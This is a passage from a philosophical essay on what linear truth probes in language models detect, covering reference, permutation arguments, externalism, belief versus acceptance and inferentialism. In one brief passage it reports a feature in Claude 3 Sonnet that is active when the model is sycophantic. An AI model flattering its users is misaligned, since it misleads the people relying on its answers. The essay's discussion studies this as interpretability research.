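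Reference lets such a theory cover many sentences with few statements. With ten names and ten predicates that each take one name, there are 100 simple sentences. We could give each its own T-sentence, but 20 statements about the names and predicates cover them all. Williams points out that someone who learned the language this way and then forgot one name would lose ten sentences at once. Under the parts requirement, we look for the same pattern in a model. If Davidson is right, once a model shows this pattern and has the right truth conditions, there is nothing more to discover about what its parts refer to.

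According to Williams, Davidson accepted that Field's approach would work if someone could explain reference in other terms, but doubted that anyone could. Williams has some sympathy with this doubt, because the explanation would have to cover words for unobservable and abstract things, as well as modifiers and connectives. Field had already considered a related objection, which he attributed to W. V. Quine, that T-sentences make "true" clear enough and that anyone who asks for more is trying to attach language to reality from outside all our theories. Field replied that the demand for more comes from inside our theories, since physics rules out a nonphysical link between words and things.

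### Swapping Paris and Tokyo

Davidson also held that more than one relation between words and objects would serve a theory of truth equally well. Quine had argued something similar. *Dissonant Notes on the Theory of Reference* recounts his view that no behaviour could show whether a foreign word is true of rabbits or of undetached parts of rabbits. The permutation argument supports the same conclusion by simply exchanging objects. Williams gives a general recipe for this, which we can apply to the toy language of five places.

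Let Paris and Tokyo be each other's partners, and let everything else be its own partner. The new scheme changes both the names and the predicates:

- "Paris" refers to Tokyo, and "Tokyo" refers to Paris. "Lyon", "France" and "Japan" refer to the same places as before.
- "is a city" applies to a thing if and only if the thing's partner is a city.
- "is in" holds between two things if and only if the partner of the first is in the partner of the second.

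| Sentence | Condition under the new scheme | What this amounts to | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is a city. | Tokyo's partner is a city. | Paris is a city. | true |
| Paris is in France. | Tokyo's partner is in France's partner. | Paris is in France. | true |
| Tokyo is in France. | Paris's partner is in France's partner. | Tokyo is in France. | false |
| Paris is in Tokyo. | Tokyo's partner is in Paris's partner. | Paris is in Tokyo. | false |
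| Lyon is in France. | Lyon's partner is in France's partner. | Lyon is in France. | true |

Each name now refers to the partner of its original place, and the predicates' new meanings undo this swap, so all thirty simple sentences keep their truth values. Sentences built from them with "not" and "and" do too, because their truth values depend only on those of their parts.

For sentences with "some", we have to check satisfaction. A sequence that begins with Tokyo satisfies "x₁ is a city and not x₁ is in France" under the old scheme, and one that begins with Paris satisfies it under the new scheme, because Paris's partner is a city outside France. In general, a sequence satisfies a formula under the old scheme if and only if the sequence of partners satisfies it under the new one. Every sequence is the sequence of partners of some sequence. So if at least one sequence satisfies a formula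 under one scheme, at least one does under the other, and no sentence with "some" changes its truth value either.

The new scheme also preserves truth conditions. If France gave Paris to Japan, "Paris is in France" would become false under both schemes. Both imply the same T-sentences, though deriving them under the new scheme takes an extra step about partners. Both therefore satisfy Convention T, even though they assign "Paris" different referents.

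Truth values alone do even less than truth conditions to determine what words refer to. If "Paris" referred to Lyon and "Lyon" referred to Paris, with the predicates unchanged, all thirty simple sentences would keep their truth values, because both places are cities in France and neither is in the other. But some truth conditions would change. If a treaty gave Lyon to Japan, "Lyon is in France" would still be true under this scheme, because "Lyon" would refer to Paris.

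### What this means for a truth probe

The labels in a truth-probe dataset are the same whether "Paris" refers to Paris or, with the adjusted predicates, to Tokyo, so the probe is the same too. Sentences such as "Bats can see" can distinguish truth from common belief, but no sentence can distinguish the two reference schemes. A probe could therefore classify every sentence of the language correctly and still give no evidence about which scheme is right.

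Causal interventions on the model can't distinguish the two schemes either. Suppose we replace the activation over "Paris" in "Paris is in Japan" with one taken over "Tokyo", and the truth score rises. This result fits both schemes, because "Tokyo is in Japan" is true under both. Exchanging partners changes only our description of what the model's states stand for, not the computation itself, so a better experiment wouldn't detect it. Interventions can still show that a model has a reusable state for "Paris", which is what it needs to meet the parts requirement.

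### What could rule out the swap

A causal theory of reference offers the most direct reply. Field describes Saul Kripke's suggestion that "Cicero" refers to Cicero because a causal network runs from the man to the people who first used the name, and from them to us. The name "Paris" was likewise passed down from people who had dealings with Paris. The swapped scheme implies the right T-sentences, but it makes "Paris" refer to Tokyo, which played no part in that history. Field doubted that causes could fully explain reference, even for names of past physical objects, but thought Kripke had found part of the explanation.

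Hilary Putnam, who also used permutation arguments, objected that "reference is a causal relation" is one more sentence, and that we can reinterpret "causal" along with everything else. Causal theorists answer that their condition is for the causal relation itself to hold between the name and the thing, not for this sentence to come out true. Whether that answer succeeds depends on whether we can take for granted what our own word "causal" refers to when we explain reference, as we do when we explain other things.

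David Lewis defended another reply in the 1980s. Some properties mark real similarities between things, while others group things arbitrarily. Lewis called the first kind more natural and held that, when several meanings fit how people use a predicate, the more natural ones are better candidates. The swapped "is in" is the ordinary relation with an exception for two cities, which makes it less natural and so a worse candidate. Someone who grew up with the swapped relation might describe ours as the one with the exception, so Lewis needs naturalness to be a feature of the world and not of our vocabulary.

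Naturalness can't rule out every alternative. Swapping Paris and Lyon leaves the predicates unchanged, so they are just as natural as before. A larger vocabulary would help here, because "Paris is the capital of France" would be false under the swap. The program that stores five places as numbers has a similar problem, since being in a folder may be about as natural a relation as being in a country. A model with information about thousands of places has a much more distinctive structure, which few other collections of things would fit.

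A third reply still relies only on evidence about sentences, but restricts the information we may use to derive T-sentences. Under the swapped scheme, we can derive the usual T-sentence for "Paris is in France" only by adding that Tokyo's partner is Paris. Williams notes that the permutation argument depends on whether we allow this extra information. But a label records only whether a sentence is true, so restricting derivations would not make the labels more informative.

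### Where a model's words come from

On Bertrand Russell's older theory of reference, as Field explains it, most names refer through descriptions, and the most basic words in those descriptions refer to things we know by direct acquaintance. This would be a serious obstacle for a language model trained only on text, which has no such acquaintance with Paris, for example. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) applies Russell's view to text-only models and concludes that the sentence parts they represent don't refer to an external reality, at least not directly.

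*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) argues that reference doesn't require this kind of contact. It imagines a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from a one-sentence article. The article falsely states that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats this, he says something false about Peano, although the description fits Gödel. Luke has no experience of Peano and couldn't tell the two men apart. The name he uses refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, their pattern would have no such history and would refer to nobody.

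General words work the same way. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false. That person's word "beech" still refers to beeches, partly because of the word's history and partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts. This is externalism about reference, the view that facts outside a speaker's mind help determine what the speaker's words refer to.

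A model's training text has a history too. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of sensory contact doesn't in itself prevent a model from referring to things. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and has learned English from a screen, and they think most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. For them, the question is whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense, which they don't claim to have settled. A speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a word as the community does, and they leave open whether models can have one. But they warn against demanding more of models than of children, who refer to things without a theory of reference.

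If reference depends on history, we can't tell from a model's weights whether its words refer. Two models could have identical weights and give identical answers, even though only one model's words refer. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, imagine a similar case, in which a model is trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. They suggest that its output would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent it was. They mean this as a criticism of Mandelkern and Linzen, but an externalist can agree, because the ant trails lack the history that human texts have.

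### Which words have the right kind of history

Baggio and Murphy accept the argument for proper names and for natural kind terms such as "water", but not for language in general. They think that "democracy" and "mathematics" trace back to concepts that people use to organise information, not to objects at the start of a causal chain. "Here" and "now" require a speaker located in space and time. Models also process tokens, which don't always match words. One tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and it is hard to see how "lessness" could have a history of referring to anything.

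Truth-probe datasets contain names such as "Baghdad" and "China", the sort of words that causal theories of reference handle best. But the datasets also contain "is in", which doesn't name an object that someone once pointed at, and Marks and Tegmark's sentences about numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Numbers don't cause anything, so something besides causal history would have to help connect those sentences to what they are about, in people as well as in models.

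Baggio and Murphy also have a more basic objection. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what happens in a speaker's mind, and they hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. On their account, we understand one another because our private languages overlap enough, not because we share words with fixed links to objects. They think this account can't explain current models' words either, because the models lack the necessary cognitive systems.

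They are still uneasy about denying reference altogether. If "Peano" refers to nobody when a model writes "Peano taught in Bologna", the sentence is false only under a reader's interpretation, and there is no standard apart from competing interpretations for checking what models write. One solution they consider is to count the character a model plays in conversation, not the model itself, as the member of the linguistic community.

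### Whether words need intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that externalists have left out the speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though a baseball bat is stuck there. What "bat" means on this occasion depends on what Sita intended. Deference also requires an intention. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has the name from other people but doesn't use it to refer to the emperor.

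Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, even implicit ones. Training adjusts a model to predict tokens, and the same kind of network can be trained on brain scans or protein data. The model assigns "bat" the same vector for the animal and the sports equipment, so they conclude that nothing inside it could determine which one the word means. On their view, when a model's answer seems meaningful, readers are supplying "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

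The claim about vectors holds only at the start of the computation. Attention then adds information from earlier words. Schüle gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in a sentence about children and in "theatrical play". Later activations can therefore distinguish the two kinds of bat, but only if the text makes clear which is meant. "A bat is stuck in the window" leaves both readings open, and a person's intention would decide between them. Similarly, when "Paris" is the first word, the activation at that word can't distinguish the city in France from the town in Texas, so a state that represents one or the other would have to be at a later position.

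Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine that the people whose writing trains a model speak English*, which has the syntax of English but a very different interpretation. If all the statistical properties of the text stayed the same, the model would plausibly learn the same weights. The permutation argument shows how the text could stay the same. A community that used "Paris" for Tokyo and adjusted all its predicates to match would accept exactly the sentences that we do.

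Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English* to argue against the idea that a model's output inherits meaning from its training text, somewhat as a photocopy inherits meaning from the original. But a photocopier would also print the same marks if the original were in English*, and they agree that photocopies usually mean something. So a process can pass on meaning without responding to it. The important difference is that a model writes new sentences, and the two sides disagree about whether the old words keep their meanings in those sentences.

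### The test sentences and the model's inner states

The debate so far concerns words that a model writes, but a truth probe usually reads activations computed from words that somebody else wrote. When Marks and Tegmark test a model on "The city of Baghdad is in China", the name "Baghdad" refers to the city because of how people use it. The sentence would be false even if no language model had ever existed. Similarly, a machine could sort exam answers about Paris into correct and incorrect ones even if nothing inside it referred to Paris. So a probe can meet the match requirement whether or not the model meets the reference requirement.

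Some test sentences are less clear-cut because a language model wrote them. Mishra and colleagues had a model rewrite their medical exam questions in other styles. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the rewritten questions have only the meaning that readers give them. The labels still make sense because they come from the original exam, but they apply to the sentences as people interpret them.

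The reference requirement applies to the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), set aside the model's output and propose that its activations refer to objects and have truth conditions. They answer the worry that a model has no sensory contact with objects by describing an indirect causal chain. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the activations a model computes when it reads about cats. They add that a state can represent something without being caused by it. A barometer reading, for example, represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both.

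Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A very intelligent octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two people send each other. Then one of them invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus can't connect the word with anything, since it has never seen objects on the islands. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they think a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about what produced the text, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They concede that there is little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses like these. They also point out that the objection doesn't apply in the same way to models that receive images as well as text.

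Even a good hypothesis could get the structure right but the objects wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that several networks of properties can have the same structure, in which case structure alone doesn't determine which of them a state refers to. This is the permutation problem applied to activations. They suggest combining structure with other conditions, such as causal links or the history of selection during training.

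People pass the word "Paris" on to one another and mean to keep using it for the same city. Activations aren't passed on this way, so the word's history doesn't automatically determine what an activation stands for. An activation also has many causes, including the city, texts about the city and the word's spelling, and a causal theory has to explain why it would stand for the city rather than one of the others. Evidence about this would have to include where the training text came from and how it shaped the activation, and training a probe on true and false labels provides neither.

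## Representationalist accounts of what a probe finds

Representationalists explain thought and meaning by relations between inner states, or signs, and the world. These relations include causal history, carrying information about a thing, sharing its structure, and having the function of tracking it. Suppose a model reads "Lyon is in France." and its activation over the full stop lies near the true end of a truth direction. Theories based on these relations differ on what the activation's position represents, if it represents anything.

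### Four theories applied to a truth direction

Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely where there is smoke. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this as mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a feature z is present, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the inner state R. If z is truth and half of a set of statements are true, H(z) is 1 bit. If a statement's position along the direction correctly predicts its truth value 90% of the time, for true and false statements alike, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the position carries about 0.53 bits of information about truth.

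Truth directions easily meet this condition, but so do many other things. A direction that was wrong 90% of the time would also carry 0.53 bits, because the formula gives the same value whether the correlation is positive or negative. And if common belief agrees with truth on every statement in the set, the position along the direction carries as much information about common belief as about truth. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a stricter version by the philosopher Fred Dretske, on which a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state and suitable background conditions. A truth direction could meet that standard only if the background conditions were narrow enough to exclude its mistakes.

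On causal theories, what a state represents depends on what causes it. Jerry Fodor's version allows for error. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but it wouldn't if zebras didn't cause that thought too. For the position a probe reads to represent truth on Fodor's test, popular falsehoods would have to produce it only because truths do. In the *Believe It or Not* experiments, probes largely scored falsehoods as true after models had trained on documents asserting them. This suggests that the position doesn't depend on truths in that way, and that assertion in the training text is enough to produce it. However, a person who met the same falsehood in every source would come to believe it too, so the result also fits the idea that the position works like a belief, which can be false when the evidence is misleading.

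Structural theories compare inner states with maps. A map represents a city because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory adds that some operation must also use the relations between inner states to compute relations between the things they represent. Attention can do this, since it compares activations. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes to recover the locations of places from Llama-2's activations. If the model used that layout to judge whether Lyon is in France, it would represent geography structurally in Mallory's sense.

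A truth direction, though, arranges statements rather than places. The structure it could share with truth is logical. A statement and its negation should lie at opposite ends, and an "and" sentence should lie at the true end only if both its parts do. But any complete and consistent story has this structure. In a story that moves Lyon to Japan and adjusts everything else to fit, "Lyon is in Japan" is true, "Lyon is not in Japan" is false, and "and" sentences follow the usual rule. Logical structure alone therefore can't make the true end of the direction represent actual truth rather than truth in that story.

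On teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from a process of selection. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution preserved it because it helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give states functions as evolution does, since it retains weights that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that evolution works on random mutations while training makes directed adjustments.

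Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer network fits this theory well, because separating true from false statements lowered its prediction error. But the true attribute there is the one that the training data usually pair with the subject, so tracking truth and tracking what the text usually states would have helped equally. In real text the two differ, and training on prediction alone favours tracking what the text states. Later training that rewards accurate answers could shift the function towards truth, at least where the people or programs giving the rewards can tell which answers are true.

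### Criteria for language models

David Chalmers observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that many theorists now explain what a state represents by both what produces it and what it does. Harding's three criteria for language models, which are information, use and possible misrepresentation, also combine the two.

Suppose a model is asked whether "Lyon is in France" is true. Truth directions carry the information needed to answer, and shifting activations along them changes the answers. But shifts along a direction for merely probable text also changed answers, so we need to know which information the model was using. Yetman describes Harding's proposed check for such cases, which is that after an intervention on one property, probes for other properties should still give their original results. If shifting the Lyon statement's activations towards "false" also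 changed the score of a probe for common belief, we couldn't attribute the new answer to truth alone.

Yetman rejects Harding's third criterion. A map of Toronto that is accurate only in its highways would serve a driver who used only highways, and someone who held a perfect map the wrong way round would still get lost. Yetman therefore argues that correct and incorrect representation don't by themselves explain success and failure, and that a definition of representation needn't mention misrepresentation. The criterion still brings out a difficulty, which is that we can't identify errors until we know what a sentence's position along the probe's direction represents. A position near the true end for "Bats are blind" is an error if it represents truth, but correct if it represents common belief.

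In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein treat possible misrepresentation as automatic, since anything that assigns truth values can assign the wrong ones. Their own four criteria for a belief-like state are matters of degree. Experiments described in earlier sections bear on all four:

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence on truth directions |
|---|---|---|
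| Accuracy | right verdicts where the model should know the answer | strong for simple facts |
| Coherence | consistent verdicts across rewordings and logical combinations | good for "not" after varied training, inconclusive for "and" and "or", mixed for rewordings |
| Uniformity | one way of reading verdicts on every subject | good across simple facts in larger models, poor for harder arithmetic and some instructed falsehoods |
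| Use | the model relies on the state as it would on a belief | shifts change true-or-false answers and some later predictions |

The accuracy criterion resembles the principle of charity, which Davidson and David Lewis used to explain how we could interpret a stranger. An interpreter of an unknown language starts with simple subjects, such as whether it is raining, rather than difficult ones, such as monetary policy, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the simple ones. Likewise, a model can meet the accuracy criterion while holding many false beliefs about difficult subjects.

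Coherence is a useful test when nobody knows the answer. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't accept both that it is even and that it is odd. Like logical structure, however, coherence isn't enough to identify truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of truth in some other possible world, which also passes the coherence test.

Uniformity is required partly for convenience. If a model records truth in opposite directions for different subjects, as Marks and Tegmark's 13B model did for "larger than" and "smaller than", Herrmann and Levinstein count this as two ways of reading verdicts. But they would accept a method that used later layers when sentences were more complex, provided it worked across many subjects.

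Use is the hardest criterion to test. In the board game Othello, researchers can check whether changing a model's record of one square changes which moves it treats as legal. A belief about Lyon is harder to test because it could affect countless answers. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and seeing whether it then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain. Similarly, we could shift the activation for "Lyon is in France" towards "false" and ask which phrasebook to pack for Lyon. If the model relied on the verdict, it should become less likely to recommend French. This test needs care because what a model writes also depends on its aims, and someone needs true beliefs about Lyon as much to mislead a traveller as to help one.

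A model that looked up its verdicts in a memorised list could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria and still fail the parts requirement. Their criteria are meant to define what makes a state belief-like, and whether the state has parts doesn't matter for that purpose.

### Believing a sentence and calling it true

Herrmann and Levinstein describe an internal representation of truth as a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags in producing output. This description covers two different things: a model might treat "Lyon is in France" as true, by relying on it when recommending a phrasebook, or it might have a concept of truth and apply it to the sentence. A dog that runs to its bowl treats it as true that there is food in it, but presumably has no concept of truth and no beliefs about sentences.

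Chalmers discusses a feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model is being sycophantic. A flatterer needn't be thinking about flattery, or even have the concept, so the feature may mark how the model is behaving instead of a concept it is using. Similarly, a truth direction may mark which contents a model accepts without being its concept of truth.

Tarski's T-sentences separate the two kinds of state:

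"Lyon is in France" is true if and only if Lyon is in France.

The right side gives the content of an ordinary belief about a city, while the left side gives the content of a belief about a sentence. Holding the second belief requires the concept of truth and some way of referring to the sentence. Someone who has the concept of truth can also reason about sentences without repeating them. For example, they can conclude that Lyon is in France from "Everything Anna wrote is true" and "Anna wrote 'Lyon is in France'".

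A truth probe trained on the usual data can't tell these states apart, as four sentences show:

| Sentence | Should the model accept it? | Does it call a sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France. | yes | no |
| Lyon is in Japan. | no | no |
| "Lyon is in France" is true. | yes | yes |
| "Lyon is in Japan" is true. | no | yes |

Most truth-probe datasets contain only sentences like those in the top two rows. A probe trained on them can learn the distinction in the middle column, between what the model accepts and what it rejects. A concept of truth should be active in both of the bottom rows, including the one the model rejects. Models use the word "true" competently, so they may well have such a concept, but the truth direction is not evidence that they do.

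A model might also apply the concept of truth silently to plain statements. Researchers could look for a direction that separates the bottom two rows from the top two, then suppress it and see whether verdicts on plain statements change. If the verdicts stayed the same, the model would be judging whether Lyon is in France without using a concept of truth. Marks and Tegmark's interventions can't settle this, because their prompts had the model complete "This statement is:" with TRUE or FALSE, so an intervention could change either the model's judgment about the city or the word it chooses to describe the sentence.

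Tarski defined the predicate "true", so his definition gives the content of the concept of truth. It also applies to ordinary beliefs, because a theorist can use its clauses to state when a belief is true even if the believer has never thought about truth. This requires the theorist, but not the model, to have the concept of truth.

If a truth direction marks what a model believes, a perfect probe would repeat the model's mistakes, so finding that direction isn't the same as finding truth.

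### From a correlation to an attitude

On Yetman's account, a state that carries information represents it if three further conditions hold: the system can exploit the information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman doesn't claim that these conditions are necessary. When a simple probe succeeds, that is evidence that the first condition holds, because a large network should be able to use anything that a weighted sum can extract.

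But a model may not use information that it is able to use. Bogdan and Lindsey found a readable copy of one character's trait that a model mostly ignored when asked about that trait. Yetman therefore relies on interventions, not probes, for the conditions about behaviour and causal role. An intervention with no effect doesn't prove that the targeted state played no causal role, because a second state may be sufficient for the same output. Similarly, a house struck by lightning during a kitchen fire would have burned down even without the lightning.

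Yetman also answers Levinstein and Herrmann's worry that a probe may have found a mere correlate of truth. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain uses them as information about objects. Similarly, a state that correlates most directly with common belief could still carry information about truth. This is a good reply to the view that indirect correlations are worthless. But the visual cells inform the brain about objects because of how later processing uses them. To extend the comparison to truth, we would need evidence of similar processing in a model, for example that it stops representing "Bats are blind" as true when given good evidence against it. Yetman doesn't explain what determines a state's content, and a probe's success doesn't explain it either.

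Chalmers wants to use a model's mechanisms to log its propositional attitudes, not just the information the mechanisms carry. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". A list of propositions would not be enough either, because it wouldn't show whether the model believes a proposition, aims to make it true, or merely supposes it for the sake of argument.

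A propositional probe might identify the content In(Lyon, France), while a truth probe identified the attitude of accepting it. Because activations are temporary, together they would find what Chalmers calls a judgment, an attitude that is active at the moment. A standing belief would be stored in the weights. But Chalmers notes that researchers need to know which propositions are true before they can train such probes, that most probes are limited to propositions chosen in advance, and that the method doesn't obviously extend to goals.

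Supposition would be a good test of this proposal. After "Suppose that Lyon is in Japan", a model can reason about what language people there would speak without believing the supposition. A probe for belief should give "Lyon is in Japan" a low score throughout. Existing probes may not do this, because in Schouten and colleagues' picture descriptions, even a premise labelled incorrect in the prompt affected the score of a later statement. These probes might respond to any claim put forward in the text, whether or not the model believes it.

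Chalmers avoids disputes about whether models have minds by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims for 70. It is easier to show that a model has attitudes of this kind, but the claim is weaker. No part of the thermostat has to stand for the room separately from its temperature, whereas content in Tarski's sense has parts that correspond to names and predicates.

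Chalmers also considers the objection that content depends on a system's surroundings, which its internal states don't reveal. One answer is to use descriptions that don't assume particular surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. For Lyon, the description might be "the city that people call 'Lyon'". Researchers could then interpret a model without first settling what its states refer to, but this would leave open whether the model meets the reference requirement.

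### Whether a model has anything that could be true

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that current models lack something more basic than a concept of truth. The argument starts from hallucinations, the false statements that models make up:

1. To avoid hallucinating, a model must represent whether what it states is true.
2. To represent truth, it must represent the things that are true or false, which are propositions.
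3. Current models have no suitable representation of propositions.
4. So truth can't constrain what they write in the way that factual discourse requires.

The article defines a proposition as a separate, recombinable unit that can be true or false. Each unit must have a definite semantic value and a link to a checkable state of affairs, and researchers must be able to find and change it independently. As evidence that models lack such units, the article cites an attempt to correct a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to "Windhoek". After the correction, the model became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

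Hallucinations alone don't support the third step. The article says that representing truth is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding them, so a model could represent truth and still hallucinate. Li and colleagues' results fit this possibility, because their probes were much more accurate on TruthfulQA than the model's written answers.

The Namibia example is better evidence, but it concerns the weights, where a model stores what it has learned. Mallory distinguishes the contents of weights from those of activations. Researchers can shift the activation for "Lyon is in France" during a single run without changing the weights, so the model's later answers about Moscow stay the same. In that sense, an activation can be changed independently even if a stored fact cannot. The article also concedes that models represent simple propositions, spread over many vectors, and that researchers have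 found directions associated with factual content. It therefore disagrees with Chalmers mainly about the form propositions must take inside a model.

The article's ideal is a model in which each simple proposition has its own vector, independent of all the others. Such a model would be less Tarskian. "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is a city" would be separate entries, and nothing in the design would make "Lyon" contribute the same value to both, as it must under the parts requirement. Some of the overlap between stored facts, which the article treats as a defect, might come from parts that many facts share, although the Moscow error is clearly unwanted.

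The article also argues against Chalmers from the principle of charity. It claims that models produce so much falsehood that we can't interpret them as having mostly true beliefs, and so can't attribute beliefs to them at all. Chalmers replies that models consistently answer many questions correctly. This seems right, since charity requires agreement mainly on ordinary matters, and Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion is limited in the same way. Only the article's demand for a link between each proposition and a state of affairs still stands. That demand is close to the reference requirement, and no probe has shown that a model meets it.

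### Believing and accepting

A truth direction might also mark something weaker than belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. A traveller who believes that the train to Lyon leaves at ten may accept, for planning purposes, that it leaves at half past nine, because missing it would have serious consequences.

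Accepted propositions can guide behaviour, occur across many subjects and fit together fairly well. Friedman and Duede therefore argue that many states would pass tests for both belief and acceptance. Philosophers usually separate the two by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance may change with the stakes. Ordinary truth-probe datasets keep the evidence and the stakes fixed, so results from a probe trained on them can't show whether it has found belief or acceptance.

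This is a sound objection to existing datasets, but it doesn't rule out better ones. Researchers could state the same departure time in prompts where missing the train would make someone miss either a coffee or an operation, and separately vary whether the timetable is current. A belief score should change with whether the timetable is current, but not with what the person would miss. Friedman and Duede themselves describe designing such a dataset as a research task.

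Von Klinski and colleagues have already run a similar test with instructions. Their retrained probe still tracked the facts when the prescribed answer was false, so the activations contained a judgment that stayed the same when the prescribed answer changed, as a belief should. The test is only partial, however, because it varied instructions rather than practical stakes.

Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should combine internal methods with studies of behaviour across many contexts. Behaviour alone wouldn't be enough. Yetman imagines Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may have used a map, tried every road, or kept turning right out of habit, and her arrival doesn't show which. Variation across contexts is also open to interpretation, because some philosophers think people have fragmented beliefs, with different ones active in different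 situations. A score that varied with context might then indicate either acceptance or a fragmented belief, and researchers would have to check whether it responded to evidence.

The distinction between belief and acceptance matters a great deal for predicting what a model will do, but less for whether a probe finds truth in Tarski's sense. If the train leaves at ten, "The train leaves at half past nine" is false whether the traveller believes it or only accepts it, because both attitudes have the same truth condition. That condition would be Tarskian if it depended on what the parts of the state stand for, and even a probe that perfectly separated belief from acceptance might not show whether it does.

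## Anti-representationalist accounts of what a probe finds

Anti-representationalists explain what words mean by how people use them. Most accept that "Lyon" refers to Lyon and that a probe can sort true statements from false ones, but they deny that a relation between the name and the city explains why the name means what it does. So they can accept the probe results without concluding that a model's states get their meaning from standing for things.

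### Rorty's objection to the mirror

Richard Rorty gave this tradition its best-known statement in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), which rejects the idea that language mirrors the world. Arai and Tsugawa's *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) traces his argument to Wilfrid Sellars, who held that we justify beliefs only within a "space of reasons". If someone asks why you think Lyon is in France, you can show them a map. If they doubt the map, you can explain how surveyors made it. Each answer is another claim they could question, and you never compare your belief with the world itself.

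The labels in a truth-probe dataset come from this kind of checking, so a probe's accuracy measures how well its scores match what people have accepted for good reasons. On Rorty's view, no better comparison is available. But a representationalist can agree with all of this, because it concerns how we justify a sentence, not what the sentence means. Even if we can check "Lyon is in France" only against other claims, the sentence may still be about a city. To answer this objection, Rorty's side needs an account of meaning that doesn't start from reference.

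### Brandom's account of meaning

Robert Brandom's inferentialism is the most detailed account of this kind. In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, Brandom (2007) distinguishes what someone says from what they are talking about. Tarski's clauses start with what names and predicates apply to and build up to whole sentences, whereas Brandom starts with whole sentences and explains their content by their role in reasoning. For example, "Lyon is in France" supports "Lyon is in Europe", rules out "Lyon is in Japan", and follows from "Lyon is in the south-east of France". According to MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, Brandom wants to build semantics around inference and incompatibility instead of reference, truth and satisfaction, the notions Tarski used.

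Most of these inferences are good because of what words like "east" and "west" mean, not because of logical form. The relevant inferences are also those people ought to make, which may differ from those they do make. Someone who calls a coin copper is committed to its melting at 1,084°C, even if they have never thought about melting points. Brandom compares this to playing a counter in a game, which can have consequences the player hasn't noticed.

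Names and predicates can't be premises or conclusions by themselves, so Brandom defines their roles by substitution. Two expressions have the same role if replacing one with the other never turns a good inference into a bad one. If "Nippon" is another name for Japan, we can infer "Tokyo is in Nippon" from "Tokyo is in Japan", and the reverse. Substituting one name for another works in both directions if it works at all, but substituting one predicate for another may work in only one. We can infer "Lyon is a place" from "Lyon is a city", but "France is a place" doesn't imply "France is a city". Brandom uses this difference to define singular terms, the class of expressions that includes names, without mentioning what any name refers to.

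According to Brandom, "true" works somewhat like a pronoun. If Anna says that Lyon is in France and Ben replies "That's true", Ben's words take their content from Anna's sentence, as "it" takes its reference from an earlier phrase. Ben endorses her claim about Lyon without ascribing a special property to her sentence.

This account explains reference last. If a hunter points at a horse and says that it is a deer, we might report that the hunter believes of a horse that it is a deer. In Brandom's view, we vouch for the words after "of" and attribute the words after "that" to the hunter. Similarly, when researchers report that a model represents the French city of Lyon as in Japan, "the French city of Lyon" is their own description of what the model's state is about.

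An inferentialist would therefore ask how a truth direction affects the model's reasoning. If shifting "Lyon is in France" towards "false" did not change how the model treated claims that follow from it, an inferentialist could learn nothing from the direction about what the sentence means to the model, no matter how accurate the probe was.

### Covariation without meaning

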